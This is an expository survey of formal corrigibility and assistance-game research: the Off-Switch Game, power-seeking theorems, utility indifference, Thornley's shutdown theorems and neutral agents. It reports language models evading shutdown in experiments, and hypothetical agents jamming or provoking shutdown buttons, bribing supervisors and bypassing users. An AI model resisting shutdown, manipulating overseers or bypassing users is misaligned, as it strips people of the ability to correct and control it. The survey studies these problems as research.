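The human knows *θ* and the robot doesn't, but both know *P*₀. At every step they see the state, act, see each other's action and receive the same reward. A solution is a pair of policies that maximises the expected total reward. Like Dewey's value learner, the robot is unsure what it is maximising, but here the human is also a player choosing a strategy and so has a reason to teach the robot.

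Games in which two players hold private information are usually extremely hard to solve. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this one reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker who sees only part of the state. This decision-maker is a coordinator who sees everything except *θ*. At each step the coordinator gives the robot an action and gives the human a rule of the form "if *θ* is this, do that". Since only *θ* is hidden, the coordinator's problem has just |*S*| × |Θ| hidden states. It follows that some optimal robot policy depends only on the current state and the robot's current beliefs about *θ*.

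The reduced problem is still large. With five human actions and 20 possible values of *θ*, the coordinator must choose among 5²⁰ rules for the human at each step, or about 95 trillion. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) removes this exponential factor without losing optimality, using the fact that the human has full information.

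Another theorem states that in some assistance games the human should not behave like an expert. In the example used to prove it, each paperclip is worth *θ* and each staple is worth 1 − *θ*, where *θ* can be any number from 0 to 1. The human goes first and makes two staples, two paperclips or one of each. The robot then makes 90 staples, 90 paperclips or 50 of each.

Suppose *θ* is 0.49, so that each staple is worth 0.51. An expert makes two staples, worth 1.02, because one of each item is worth only 1. The robot then infers a strong preference for staples and makes 90 of them, worth 45.9. If the human makes one of each instead, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. The human loses 0.02 on their own items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Making one of each leads to a total of 51, and making two staples leads to 92(1 − *θ*), so the human does better with one of each once *θ* passes 41/92, about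 0.45. By symmetry, one of each remains the better choice until *θ* reaches 51/92, about 0.55, whereas an expert would make one of each only when *θ* is exactly 0.5.

A robot that assumes expert behaviour can also fail to learn a person's goal from what the person does. According to a lemma in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026), if an action is optimal for two candidate goals, a robot that sees it can't be certain which goal is the true one, even if the human's choices become perfectly optimal. For example, a guest who walks to the kitchen might want tea or coffee, and the robot can't tell which from the walk alone, even if the guest always acts optimally.

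All these optimal policies assume that the human and the robot have coordinated in advance. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program the human's policy.

### The Off-Switch Game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses the same idea to analyze when a robot will let someone switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth *U* to the human, but it doesn't know *U*. It can act at once, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the human to either allow the action or press the off switch.

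Suppose a gardening robot proposes to cut down a tree. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to this being worth +10 to the owner and 0.4 to it being worth −20.

- Cutting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2.
- Switching itself off is worth 0.
- Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, because a rational owner presses the switch only in the bad case.

So the robot waits. Let Δ be the value of waiting minus the value of the better alternative. The theorem states that with a rational human

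Δ = min{E[*U* | *U* > 0] · P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] · P(*U* < 0)}

Here E is an average and P a probability. Neither term can be negative, so waiting is never worse than the alternatives. It is strictly better whenever the robot assigns some probability to *U* being positive and some to *U* being negative. In the garden the two terms are 6 and 8, so Δ is 6. The robot learns from the owner's choice whether *U* is positive, so the result is a version of the principle that free information never hurts a decision-maker. If lightning, rather than the owner, pressed the switch half the time, the robot would learn nothing about *U*. Waiting would then be worth −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

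If the owner instead chooses wrongly 20% of the time and the robot is 90% sure of +10, cutting at once is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7. Waiting is worth 0.9 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 6.8, so the robot cuts without letting its owner decide. At this error rate, the robot waits only if its confidence in +10 is between 1/3 and 8/9. Below 1/3, it switches itself off.

In the extreme case, a robot that is certain of *U* has no reason to defer to a human who might err. For beliefs that follow a bell curve with mean *μ* and variance *σ*², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that

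Δ = *σ*² E[*π*′(*U*)] − |*μ*| P(*C*)

Here *π*(*U*) is the probability that the human lets the action go ahead, *π*′ is the slope of that function, and *C* is the event that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first term is large if the robot is unsure and the human reliably tells good actions from bad ones. The second term is what the robot would expect to lose if the overruling were independent of *U*.

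A robot is sometimes right to override a human. A driverless car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, for example, shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. Designers also can't solve the safety problem by making a robot doubt everything, because a robot that is too unsure of what people want is of little use to them. They have to give it the right amount of uncertainty, which is much harder to guarantee than some uncertainty. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) restates the danger that a robot too certain of what an irrational human wants has less incentive to let that human switch it off.

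The Off-Switch Game also lasts only one round. *The Oversight Game* (2025) extends it to many steps and includes the original as a special case. At each step, the AI either acts alone or asks the human. Its incentive to ask now comes from the rewards it has learned rather than from doubt about what the human wants.

### A sign error

The theorem shows that waiting is best according to the robot's own beliefs. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen when a programming error makes those beliefs wrong.

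In Carey's simplest game, a safe route is worth 1 and a risky one is worth 2 − 52*θ*. Since *θ* is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the risky route is worth 2 or −50. In 10% of cases the programmers have typed a plus instead of the minus, so the robot calculates that the risky route is worth 2 or 54. Both are more than 1, so the robot takes the risky route whatever the human says about *θ*. In half of those cases, or 5% overall, the result is −50, which takes 2.5 off the game's expected value. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other 95% of cases can add at most 1.9, and the human loses on average whatever orders they give.

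Adding an off switch along the risky route doesn't help. The faulty robot is certain that continuing is better than stopping, so it treats the order to stop as one of the human's rare mistakes. The theorem is still true but doesn't apply, because the robot's beliefs don't include the correct reward function as a possibility.

Carey then hard-codes the robot to obey the switch. The human can now order the safe route and press the switch if the robot goes the other way, which gives an expected value of 0.9. But if there is a path around the place where the switch works, the faulty robot takes it. Carey concludes that a shutdown mechanism should depend on one small module that engineers can verify, because the mechanism is meant to work when everything else has failed. This is a fair criticism of relying on uncertainty alone, but it does not refute assistance games, and Carey considers it quite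 feasible to describe a system with such a module within the same framework.

### When the machine knows more

The off-switch theorem also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, a user wants an AI assistant to delete some files. The user knows which version of the operating system is running, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is old or modern. The four combinations are equally likely, and running the code has these payoffs:

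| | Old code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (nothing is deleted) | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user can't tell whether the code is old or modern. The average payoff is −1 on version 1.0, so the user refuses, and +2 on version 2.0, so the user agrees. The expected payoff is 1. The assistant and user do better if the assistant runs old code without asking and asks only about modern code. The user then knows that any code the assistant asks about is modern, and agrees only on version 2.0. The expected payoff is (3 − 1 + 5 + 0)/4 = 7/4. This is the only optimal pair of policies, and under it the assistant bypasses a perfectly rational user half the time.

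Garber and colleagues prove that if the assistant's observations add nothing to the user's, there is an optimal pair of policies in which the assistant always asks. They also prove that if the user's observations add nothing to the assistant's, there is an optimal pair in which the assistant never asks. If the assistant can tell the user everything it has seen, always asking is optimal again, and the payoff in the example rises to 2.

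Partial remedies can make the assistant ask less often or lower the payoff. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, when the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant always asks. When the user sees the whole number, the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3, but the assistant runs one kind of code without asking. In another construction, adding a single message to the assistant's vocabulary changes it from always asking to almost never asking. If a user draws no conclusions from being asked, giving that user more information can lower the payoff, so the assistant may gain by keeping the user less informed.

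Garber and colleagues warn that an assistant that bypasses the person to maximise the payoff function could do harm if that function leaves out something the person cares about. They leave open how often this happens in practice. If the function leaves nothing out, the assistant in these examples arguably serves the person as well as anyone could. The result still matters for Friendly AI, because Yudkowsky was concerned with machines that know far more than their makers. With such machines, the guarantee of deference depends on the machine being able to tell people what it knows.

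### Values that behaviour cannot reveal

Each of these theorems assumes something about how the human's choices relate to what the human wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a robot can't learn this relation from behaviour alone, however long it watches people.

They describe a person by a reward function *R* and a "planner" *p*, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's behaviour is the policy *π* = *p*(*R*). They assume the robot already has the complete policy *π*, so further observation can't help. The robot's remaining task is to split *π* into *p* and *R*.

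Their first theorem is that every reward function *R* is compatible with every policy *π*, because a planner could ignore *R* and always produce *π*. Without further assumptions, anything the robot does has at least half the maximum possible regret under some reward function.

The usual remedy for too many explanations is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest, here measured by the length of the shortest program. Take a chess player who often blunders away her queen. Most people would say that she wants to win and overlooks things. Armstrong and Mindermann give three degenerate explanations that fit any behaviour equally well:

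- (*p*_π, 0). The reward is always zero, and the planner produces *π* regardless. She wants nothing and just makes these moves.
- (*p*_g, *R*_π). The reward is 1 for the move she actually makes in each position and 0 for any other, and the "greedy" planner picks the move with the highest immediate reward. She is perfectly rational, and all she wants is to make the moves she makes.
- (−*p*_g, −*R*_π). The reward is −1 for the move she makes and 0 for any other, and the planner picks the move with the *lowest* reward. She hates every move she makes and is perfectly irrational.

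Each of the three pairs is at most *c* bits longer than the shortest compatible pair, where *c* is small in any "reasonable" programming language. Given a program for any compatible pair, one short instruction applies the planner to the reward and produces *π*, and a few more lines turn *π* into any of the three. The language's reasonableness is an assumption, since one could design a language in which the true explanation is one bit long.

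A further proposition compares the true pair (*p*, *R*) with (−*p*, −*R*), where −*p* is the planner that reverses the sign of the reward before planning. Both pairs produce the same behaviour, because the two minus signs cancel, and they are about equally simple. Under the second pair, the chess player wants to lose and is as bad at losing as she seemed to be at winning.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture, with only an informal argument, that the sensible explanation is much *more* complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include the size of each human bias and people disagree about what counts as irrational. Even without this conjecture, the reversed pair is enough to show that Occam's razor fails, because a robot that mistook a person's aims for their opposites would do about as badly as possible.

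Asking the person doesn't avoid the theorem, because answers are also behaviour, which *π* already includes. The robot needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, premises that observation can't supply about what people tend to want or how they tend to err. They see "no reason for despair", because people judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. People must therefore share such assumptions, and a small set of them might be enough.

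This is also the best defence of the assistance game, whose definition lets designers specify assumptions of this kind. *P*₀ specifies which rewards are likely, and a model of the human describes how people act on them. The method of Malik and colleagues allows designers to drop the assumption that the human is rational, though by Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem they have to replace it with another. The theorem therefore leaves the mathematics of assistance games intact, but it means that the robot cannot work out the missing assumptions for itself.

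### A game with 10⁴⁰⁰ goals

For years, researchers solved assistance games only in toy settings with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced a Minecraft-style assistance game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A player builds a house from blocks, and the assistant helps without seeing the plan. Both gain 1 point for each correct action and lose 1 point for each incorrect one.

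A standard learning algorithm learned to build almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong and lost points. In AssistanceZero, a neural network predicts the plan and the player's next actions, and a separate search procedure, adapted from the Go and chess program AlphaZero, uses these predictions to choose what the assistant does. With a simulated player, the assistant built about 26% of the house and cut the number of actions the player took from 245 to 179. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained by imitation and 4.0 for a human expert. When the AssistanceZero assistant built walls too high and the player broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

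Laidlaw and colleagues also compared ways of modelling the human. Models that only maximise reward predicted real players badly. The best assistants were trained with models that combine planning with imitation of 18 recorded sessions by five people. This shows that a useful human model needn't assume rationality. But the experimenters had given each player the plan, displayed as a transparent blueprint, so they already knew the *θ* behind the recorded behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann's robot lacks that information, and nobody has an equivalent plan of what a person wants from life.

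The larger aim is to replace reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of training chatbots that rewards answers people rate highly. This method can reward deception, because people can be fooled. In an assistance game, the payoff depends on the person's actual goal. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest training a chatbot with a simulated user who has a hidden task, while a second language model judges whether the chatbot completed it. A chatbot that fooled the user would still score badly unless it also fooled the judge. Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, train assistants to increase a person's ability to make the changes they want, without inferring a reward.

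### Misalignment as a failure to generalise

A training signal such as people's ratings is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the designers want. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) defines misalignment as the gap between such a proxy and the designers' true objective. For example, if a driving system is trained to imitate human drivers, a version that imitates them slightly better on wide, empty roads can get a better score even if it is much worse at avoiding rare hazards.

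They propose replacing the single proxy with many separate requirements. Each requirement *t* consists of a loss function, a distribution of situations and a threshold *τ*ₜ, the highest acceptable average loss. One requirement might concern full stops at stop signs, and another might concern collisions in hazardous situations. Doing better than one threshold can't make up for missing another. A probability distribution 𝒯 over requirements represents the designers' intention as a whole.

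Let *r*ₜ(*h*) be the average loss of a system *h* on requirement *t*. The risk of *h* is the average over requirements of the squared excess above the threshold:

*R*(*h*; 𝒯) = Eₜ[max(0, *r*ₜ(*h*) − *τ*ₜ)²]

The "mis-alignment gap" is *G*(*h*) = *R*(*h*; 𝒯) − *R*(*h*; 𝒯_tr), where 𝒯_tr gives equal weight to each requirement used in training. A large gap means that the system meets the designers' other requirements much less well than those used in training.

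Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua prove that testers can estimate this gap to within *ε*, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, using on the order of log(1/*δ*)/*ε*² new requirements and the same order of test situations. They also prove that no method can do better in general, except by a constant factor. The theorem holds if losses and thresholds lie between 0 and 1, testers draw requirements and situations independently from the right distributions, and nobody changes the system in response to the tests. It holds however the system works inside, so it applies to neural networks, unlike the proofs about robots with explicit moral codes.

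A simpler theorem gives a pass-or-fail certificate. Suppose a system exceeds the threshold by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of requirements. If testers draw 600 requirements and try each in 35 situations, the chance that the system passes every one is at most 5%. This takes only 21,000 tests.

Their guarantee for training needs stronger assumptions. Some available system must meet every requirement by a margin *γ*. There must also be a learning procedure that, for any weighting of the requirements, finds a system within *ξ* of the best weighted average, where *ξ* is less than *γ*. The algorithm trains a system, raises the weight of the requirements on which it did badly, trains another, and so on. The end result is a random choice among all the trained systems. Let *ρ* = *γ* − *ξ*. For *n* training requirements, 32 log((*n* + 1)/*δ*)/*ρ*² rounds are enough for this random mixture to meet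 every requirement on average, with probability at least 1 − *δ*. With 100 requirements, *ρ* = 0.1 and *δ* = 0.05, that comes to more than 24,000 trained systems. Nobody could afford to train a large language model from scratch that many times, though fewer rounds might be enough in practice.

The training theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's definition raises the question of how many requirements a system must learn from before it satisfies ones it has never seen, but they leave this open. They also leave open how to choose 𝒯 so that it represents what people want, and every guarantee depends on that choice. If 𝒯 gives the requirement "do not kill anyone" a weight of less than 1%, a system can fail it and still qualify for the certificate.

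## Theorems about machines that accept being switched off

If a system has a serious fault that its designers' tests missed, people can limit the damage if they can switch it off. An agent is corrigible if it lets its operators correct it or switch it off and does not work to prevent either. Corrigibility is a much narrower property than Friendliness, and researchers can state most of it exactly without first defining what is good for people. The robot in the Off-Switch Game defers because it is unsure what its owner wants, but a corrigible machine should accept shutdown even when it is certain of its goal and the goal is wrong.

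### Why most goals favour staying on

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known theorem about why it is difficult to make a machine accept being switched off. Suppose a robot can stay permanently in the kitchen, in the garden, or in a cupboard where it is switched off. It maximises its average reward per step over an unlimited future, so rewards collected on the way don't matter. There are six ways to assign rewards of 1, 2 and 3 to the three places. The cupboard gets the 3 in two of them, so the robot accepts shutdown in those two and avoids it in the other four. With 99 rooms besides the cupboard, and 100 different rewards, the cupboard would be best in only 1% of the assignments.

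The general proof swaps rewards between states. If a reward function makes the cupboard the best place, exchanging the cupboard's reward with the kitchen's makes the kitchen the best place. Each such function produces a different swapped function, so at least as many reward functions favour avoiding shutdown as favour accepting it. Turner and colleagues prove this for every reward function and all its rearrangements, provided the agent can also reach some other state where it can stay forever. A machine cannot leave the off state, so it can avoid ending there only by never entering it. In Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid the ghosts, even though most of them look nothing like the game's real score. In a 2022 follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raise the bound from "at least half" to "at least three-quarters"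 for a toy environment. They suggest that perhaps one reward function in a million makes it optimal for Pac-Man to die at once.

The 2019 paper also defines the power of a state as, roughly, the average reward per step that an agent starting there could achieve, averaged over many possible reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being switched off has a power of 1/2. A state that offers a choice of two places to settle has a power of 2/3, the expected value of the better of two random numbers. But seeking power is not always optimal. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the action that leads to more power is best for only a third of random reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

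In these results, "most" means most rearrangements of a reward function, with each rearrangement counted equally. A reward function that rewards a robot for fetching coffee counts no more than one that gives it the same reward for standing in a particular corner. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers do not pick reward functions at random, that learned policies are rarely optimal, and that their theorems do not prove that a superintelligent AI would seek power.

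In 2023, Victoria Krakovna and János Kramár tried to make the theorem more applicable to trained systems. They suppose that training fixes an agent's behaviour in the situations it has met, and that every reward function consistent with that behaviour is equally likely to be the one it has learned. The swapping argument then still applies in a new situation, as long as the agent gives enough weight to the future. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) objects to the assumption of equal likelihood. A system that has learned not to steal goats or garden snakes is unlikely to steal an albino snake just because it has never seen one. This is a good objection to treating the theorem as a forecast, but a guarantee of corrigibility would also have to cover machines that generalise badly.

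The experiments that Thorstad reviews fit the theorem only loosely. Thirteen language models worked through a list of maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, evaded shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Another team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by explaining how to comply, which suggests that the models were partly confused about their instructions.

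### A button and two utility functions

The term "corrigible" comes from Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, a paper by three MIRI researchers, including Yudkowsky, and Stuart Armstrong of Oxford. They study a model with three steps. The agent takes an action *a*₁, observes whether its programmers have pressed a shutdown button, and takes a second action *a*₂. The programmers have written a utility function *U*_N for normal operation, which may contain mistakes, and a utility function *U*_S that rewards shutting down. The problem is to combine them into a single utility function *U* such that:

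1. The agent shuts down if somebody presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get somebody else to press it.
4. It builds subagents and successors only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise it maximises *U*_N.

The obvious combination uses *U*_S if somebody presses the button and *U*_N if nobody does. Suppose normal operation is worth 10, shutdown is worth 0, and the chance of a press is 50%. Leaving the button alone has an expected utility of 5. Jamming it uses up 1 unit of utility but rules out a press, which gives 9, so the agent jams it. If the designers raise the value of shutdown to 20, leaving the button alone gives 15, but frightening the programmers into pressing it gives 20. Two theorems in the paper establish that, in general, the agent will give up some utility to prevent shutdown if it is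 worth too little, and to bring it about if it is worth too much. Valuing shutdown at 10 would remove both incentives in this example, but the right value changes whenever the utility the agent expects from normal operation does.

Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, had already suggested a remedy. Armstrong imagined a guard with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would try to take control of the detonator or the guard, unless it were indifferent to the explosion. The 2015 version achieves indifference with a correction term *f* that adjusts to the agent's prospects:

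*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*_N(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) if the observation *o* shows no press

*U*(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) = *U*_S(*a*₁, *o*, *a*₂) + *f*(*a*₁) if *o* shows a press

*f*(*a*₁) = E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁] − E[*U*_S | press; *a*₁]

The first part of *f* gives the agent the utility it would have expected without a press, and the second part subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. The agent's expected utility is therefore E[*U*_N | no press; *a*₁] whether or not somebody presses the button. In the example, leaving the button alone is now worth 10 in either case, and jamming it is worth 9.

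Soares and colleagues prove that this agent meets the first requirement. After a press, *f* is a constant that *a*₂ can't change, so the agent maximises *U*_S. They also prove that it will not give up any *U*_N to change the probability of a press. Before the observation, it behaves exactly like a *U*_N maximiser that is sure nobody will press the button, which satisfies the fifth requirement, at least on one reading.

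The agent fails the fourth for the same reason. Suppose it is writing software for the machinery on a building site. If it is sure nobody will press the button, it has no reason to spend even a second making the machinery respond to the button. The paper's last theorem formalizes this. The agent prefers an action that is better by any *ε* > 0 according to *U*_N, however much worse the action is according to *U*_S.

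It can also fail the second and third requirements. Suppose the agent gets 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects 5. But it could build a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. An unpressed button would then mean the coin landed heads, so E[*U*_N | no press] would be 10, and the correction term would give the agent 10 after tails as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, and for the same reason it would dismantle an arm that pressed the button after heads. An agent that couldn't reach its own button might commit to doing something destructive whenever it was unlucky, so that people would shut it down.

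Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about hypothetical events might fix the problem with the coin. They were less hopeful about successors, because an agent that acts just like a *U*_N maximiser can't also make sacrifices to keep its successors obedient. Armstrong's version of indifference avoids that failure, but the agent then acts as if it had false beliefs and takes bad gambles. Soares and colleagues also assumed that *U*_S was given, though it is not obvious what shutting down means for an agent halfway through constructing a building.

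Koen Holtman's *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) addresses the problem of successors by putting a correction term of this kind into a safety layer, which designers can add to an agent with almost any utility function. Holtman proves that the layer works as intended in a large class of "non-hostile" universes, using a mathematical model of agents that can reason about preserving their own utility function. Unlike the 2015 agent, this one also gains an incentive to protect key parts of the layer. The proof doesn't cover universes that contain something strong enough to break the layer, and an attacker with access to the machine's code might well be able to do so.

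### Three theorems about ordinary preferences

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher then at Oxford, shows in *The shutdown problem* (2024) that the difficulty extends beyond the way Soares and colleagues combine utilities. He considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent a press, or try to cause one. The agent believes that its choice affects only the chance of a press, which is, say, 50%, 10% or 90% respectively.

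According to the first theorem, an agent that prefers to keep running will reliably try to prevent the shutdown button from being pressed, and an agent that prefers shutdown will reliably try to get it pressed. The theorem has six conditions. The agent thinks one step ahead, its preferences are transitive, and it prefers a higher chance of what it prefers. Its preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available, and shifting probability between options it likes equally makes no difference to it. It cares about the results of tampering with the button, but not about the tampering itself.

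This theorem does not apply to an agent with no preference about shutdown, but the second theorem shows that such a lack of preference must be rare. It assumes that preferences are *complete*, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is exactly indifferent. For example, an agent might discover facts and prefer more facts to fewer whenever two runs have the same length. If each run yields between 0 and 5 facts, there are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. If the agent is indifferent between a short run with 3 facts and a long run with 2, it must prefer a long run with 3 to that short run. Each short run can therefore tie with at most one long run, so the agent has a preference in at least 30 of the 36 pairs.

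The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose the agent prefers finding 4 facts today and 7 tomorrow to finding 5 on each day, and prefers finding 5 on each day to finding 5 today and being shut down tomorrow. By transitivity, it prefers 4 today and 7 tomorrow to 5 today followed by shutdown, so it will give up a fact today to be running tomorrow. The more patient the agent, the more it will give up. The agent in this example also gains two extra facts tomorrow, so the theorem doesn't show that it would give up facts just to stay on, but a useful agent will often find trades like this.

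Thorstad replies that the theorems leave out the request to shut down. A dog may want to eat something disgusting off the pavement but drop it when told to. Similarly, a request to shut down is evidence that continuing could be catastrophic, and an agent that cares about what people want will also care whether it has tampered with the button after being asked to stop. Such an agent fails the sixth condition. Thornley had considered training agents to dislike tampering, but doubted anyone could be confident that the dislike was general and strong enough. Thorstad thinks this is a worry only if the agent is already disposed to cause a catastrophe and ignore requests to stop. That is a fair account of what the theorems assume, but Thorstad's reply relies on the agent's concern for people, and a shutdown button is most useful when that concern has turned out to be defective.

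### Preferences with gaps

An agent that leaves its shutdown button alone has to violate at least one of Thornley's conditions. Thornley proposes giving up completeness. A person choosing between two very different careers may have no preference, and may still have none if one employer adds £100 to the salary. This is called a *preferential gap*, and it differs from indifference because someone who was exactly indifferent would prefer the job with the extra £100.

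Thornley's agents have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions until shutdown. The agent prefers some trajectories to others of the same length but has no preference between trajectories of different lengths. When it can choose the length for certain, it picks a length at random and then does as well as it can among trajectories of that length.

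In an uncertain world, POST and some further conditions imply a rule that Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, call Neutrality+. If options *X* and *Y* could both lead to the same set of lengths *l*, the agent picks *X* whenever

Σ_*l* *u*(*X* | *l*) > Σ_*l* *u*(*Y* | *l*)

A neutral agent adds up the expected utility of each possible run length without weighting it by the probability of that length. Suppose an agent that collects coins has a 50% chance of a short run worth 1 coin and a 50% chance of a long run worth 10. It can spend a coin on bribing its supervisor, which raises the chance of a long run to 90% but reduces the values of the runs to 0 and 9. An ordinary agent pays the bribe because its expected utility rises from 5.5 to 8.1, while a neutral agent refuses because its unweighted sum falls from 11 to 9.

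Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, devised a reward for training such agents. The agent plays the same small game many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, collecting a coin of value *c* earns

*λ*^(*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*) × *c*/*m*

Here *λ* is a constant below 1, *a* is the number of earlier rounds in which the agent chose the same length as in the current round, *k* is the number of lengths available, and *m* is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With *λ* = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that has picked the long run twice gets its reward multiplied by 0.9 if it picks the long run again and by about 1.11 if it picks the short one. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can only vary them by choosing at random. A theorem shows that any policy that maximises the expected total over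 two or more rounds randomises evenly between lengths and collects as much as possible within each.

The theorem is about optimal policies, so the experiments test whether real training comes close. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks to collect coins in small grids with a button that delays shutdown. In new grids, the agents scored about 0.75 out of 1 for how randomly they chose between run lengths. They were also 11% to 18% better than conventionally trained agents at collecting the coins available in the time they had chosen. The LessWrong post *Towards shutdownable agents* describes later experiments on two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. The test prompts let the models give something up to make a later shutdown more likely. Before training, the average probability that they did so was 0.62 for Qwen and 0.42 for Llama. Training cut these figures to 0.30 and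 0.23. These are large reductions, but even a 23% chance of interfering is far from a guarantee that a model will accept shutdown. Llama also learned to avoid influencing shutdown in cases where influencing it would have improved its score at every length.

POST alone does not settle what happens to successors. A reply to the same post concedes that POST agents would create subagents if this looked good enough for each possible length. It also argues that exact copies would be neutral too, and that the agents would not give up anything to hide what they were doing, so people could notice and intervene. Both points are reasonable, but neither is a theorem about successors.

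Thorstad's main objection is that a neutral agent randomises between a short run and a long one even when the long run would let it do vastly more good. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, but argue that neutral agents can still be useful in the wider world, where they act as if they couldn't affect when they are shut down. Such agents would neglect some ordinary precautions. If a flat battery counts as shutdown, for example, a neutral cleaning robot won't stop to recharge just so that it can clean for longer.

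Goldstein and Robinson go in the opposite direction in *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) and give the machine the goal of being shut down. If it escapes people's control, it switches itself off instead of harming anyone. Soares and colleagues identified the obvious danger, that the machine will threaten or manipulate people into pressing the button. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (2026) puts the button outside an inner sandbox and offers an "informal theorem" that developers who use this method will never create a dangerous AI. The theorem assumes that any AI capable of doing harm is preceded by a weaker one that can reach the button, that the weaker AI presses it, and that people then stop. The conclusion follows almost directly from these assumptions, though it is useful to have them written down.

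### Five ranked utilities

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats the shutdown problem as a special case of the assistance game. Utilities are non-Archimedean if no amount of a lower good can make up for the loss of a higher one. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses large gaps between weights to get much the same effect. In Aran Nayebi's version of the game, an assistant can act at once, wait for a human's approval, or switch itself off, and it can also send messages. It has five utilities, in order of priority:

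1. Deference: +1 for waiting, −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if all its messages are true, −1 if any is false.
4. Low impact: a penalty, from 0 to −1, for changing how well a range of other goals could be achieved.
5. The task itself, worth between −*B* and *B*.

The assistant maximises *α*₁*U*₁ + … + *α*₅*U*₅. Suppose *B* is 1, the weights are 10, 7, 6, 5 and 1, and any irreversible step lowers the low-impact score by at least half a point. If the assistant acts without approval, it loses 20 points for deference. It could gain at most 12 points for truthfulness, 5 for low impact and 2 for the task, 19 in all, so it waits. Nayebi's first theorem gives the general conditions on the weights under which this reasoning works for a single round. The theorem holds whatever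 the human and the assistant can each see, so it covers the cases in which Garber and colleagues found that an ordinary assistant would bypass its user.

The second theorem allows for errors. If the learned utility is never wrong by more than *ε*_model, and the assistant's plan falls short of the best one by at most *ε*_ctrl, then the probability that it acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or does something irreversible is at most *C*(*ε*_ctrl + 4*ε*_model). *C* depends on the margins between the weights and is 3.2 for the weights above. Errors of 0.01 each, in a total that can range over 46 points, already give a bound of 16%.

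The theorem requires the errors in the five estimated utilities to be small in every possible history, including situations nobody has tested, such as the first time the assistant meets a new way of fooling its supervisor. Nayebi concludes that the remaining work is ordinary machine learning, mainly gathering enough data to estimate the utilities well. But data can show only that the errors are small on average.

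The model of the switch has a more basic flaw. Nayebi defines the "off" states to include every state that results when the assistant waits and the human says "off". The switch counts as working if waiting and hearing "off" leads to one of those states, so it always works by definition, even if somebody has cut the wire, and the second utility is always zero. Designers could repair this by defining "off" independently, but they would then have to say what shutting down means for an agent that acts in many places at once, a question Soares and colleagues left open. Truthfulness also has a gap, because an assistant that sends no messages, or only true and reassuring ones, gets full marks.

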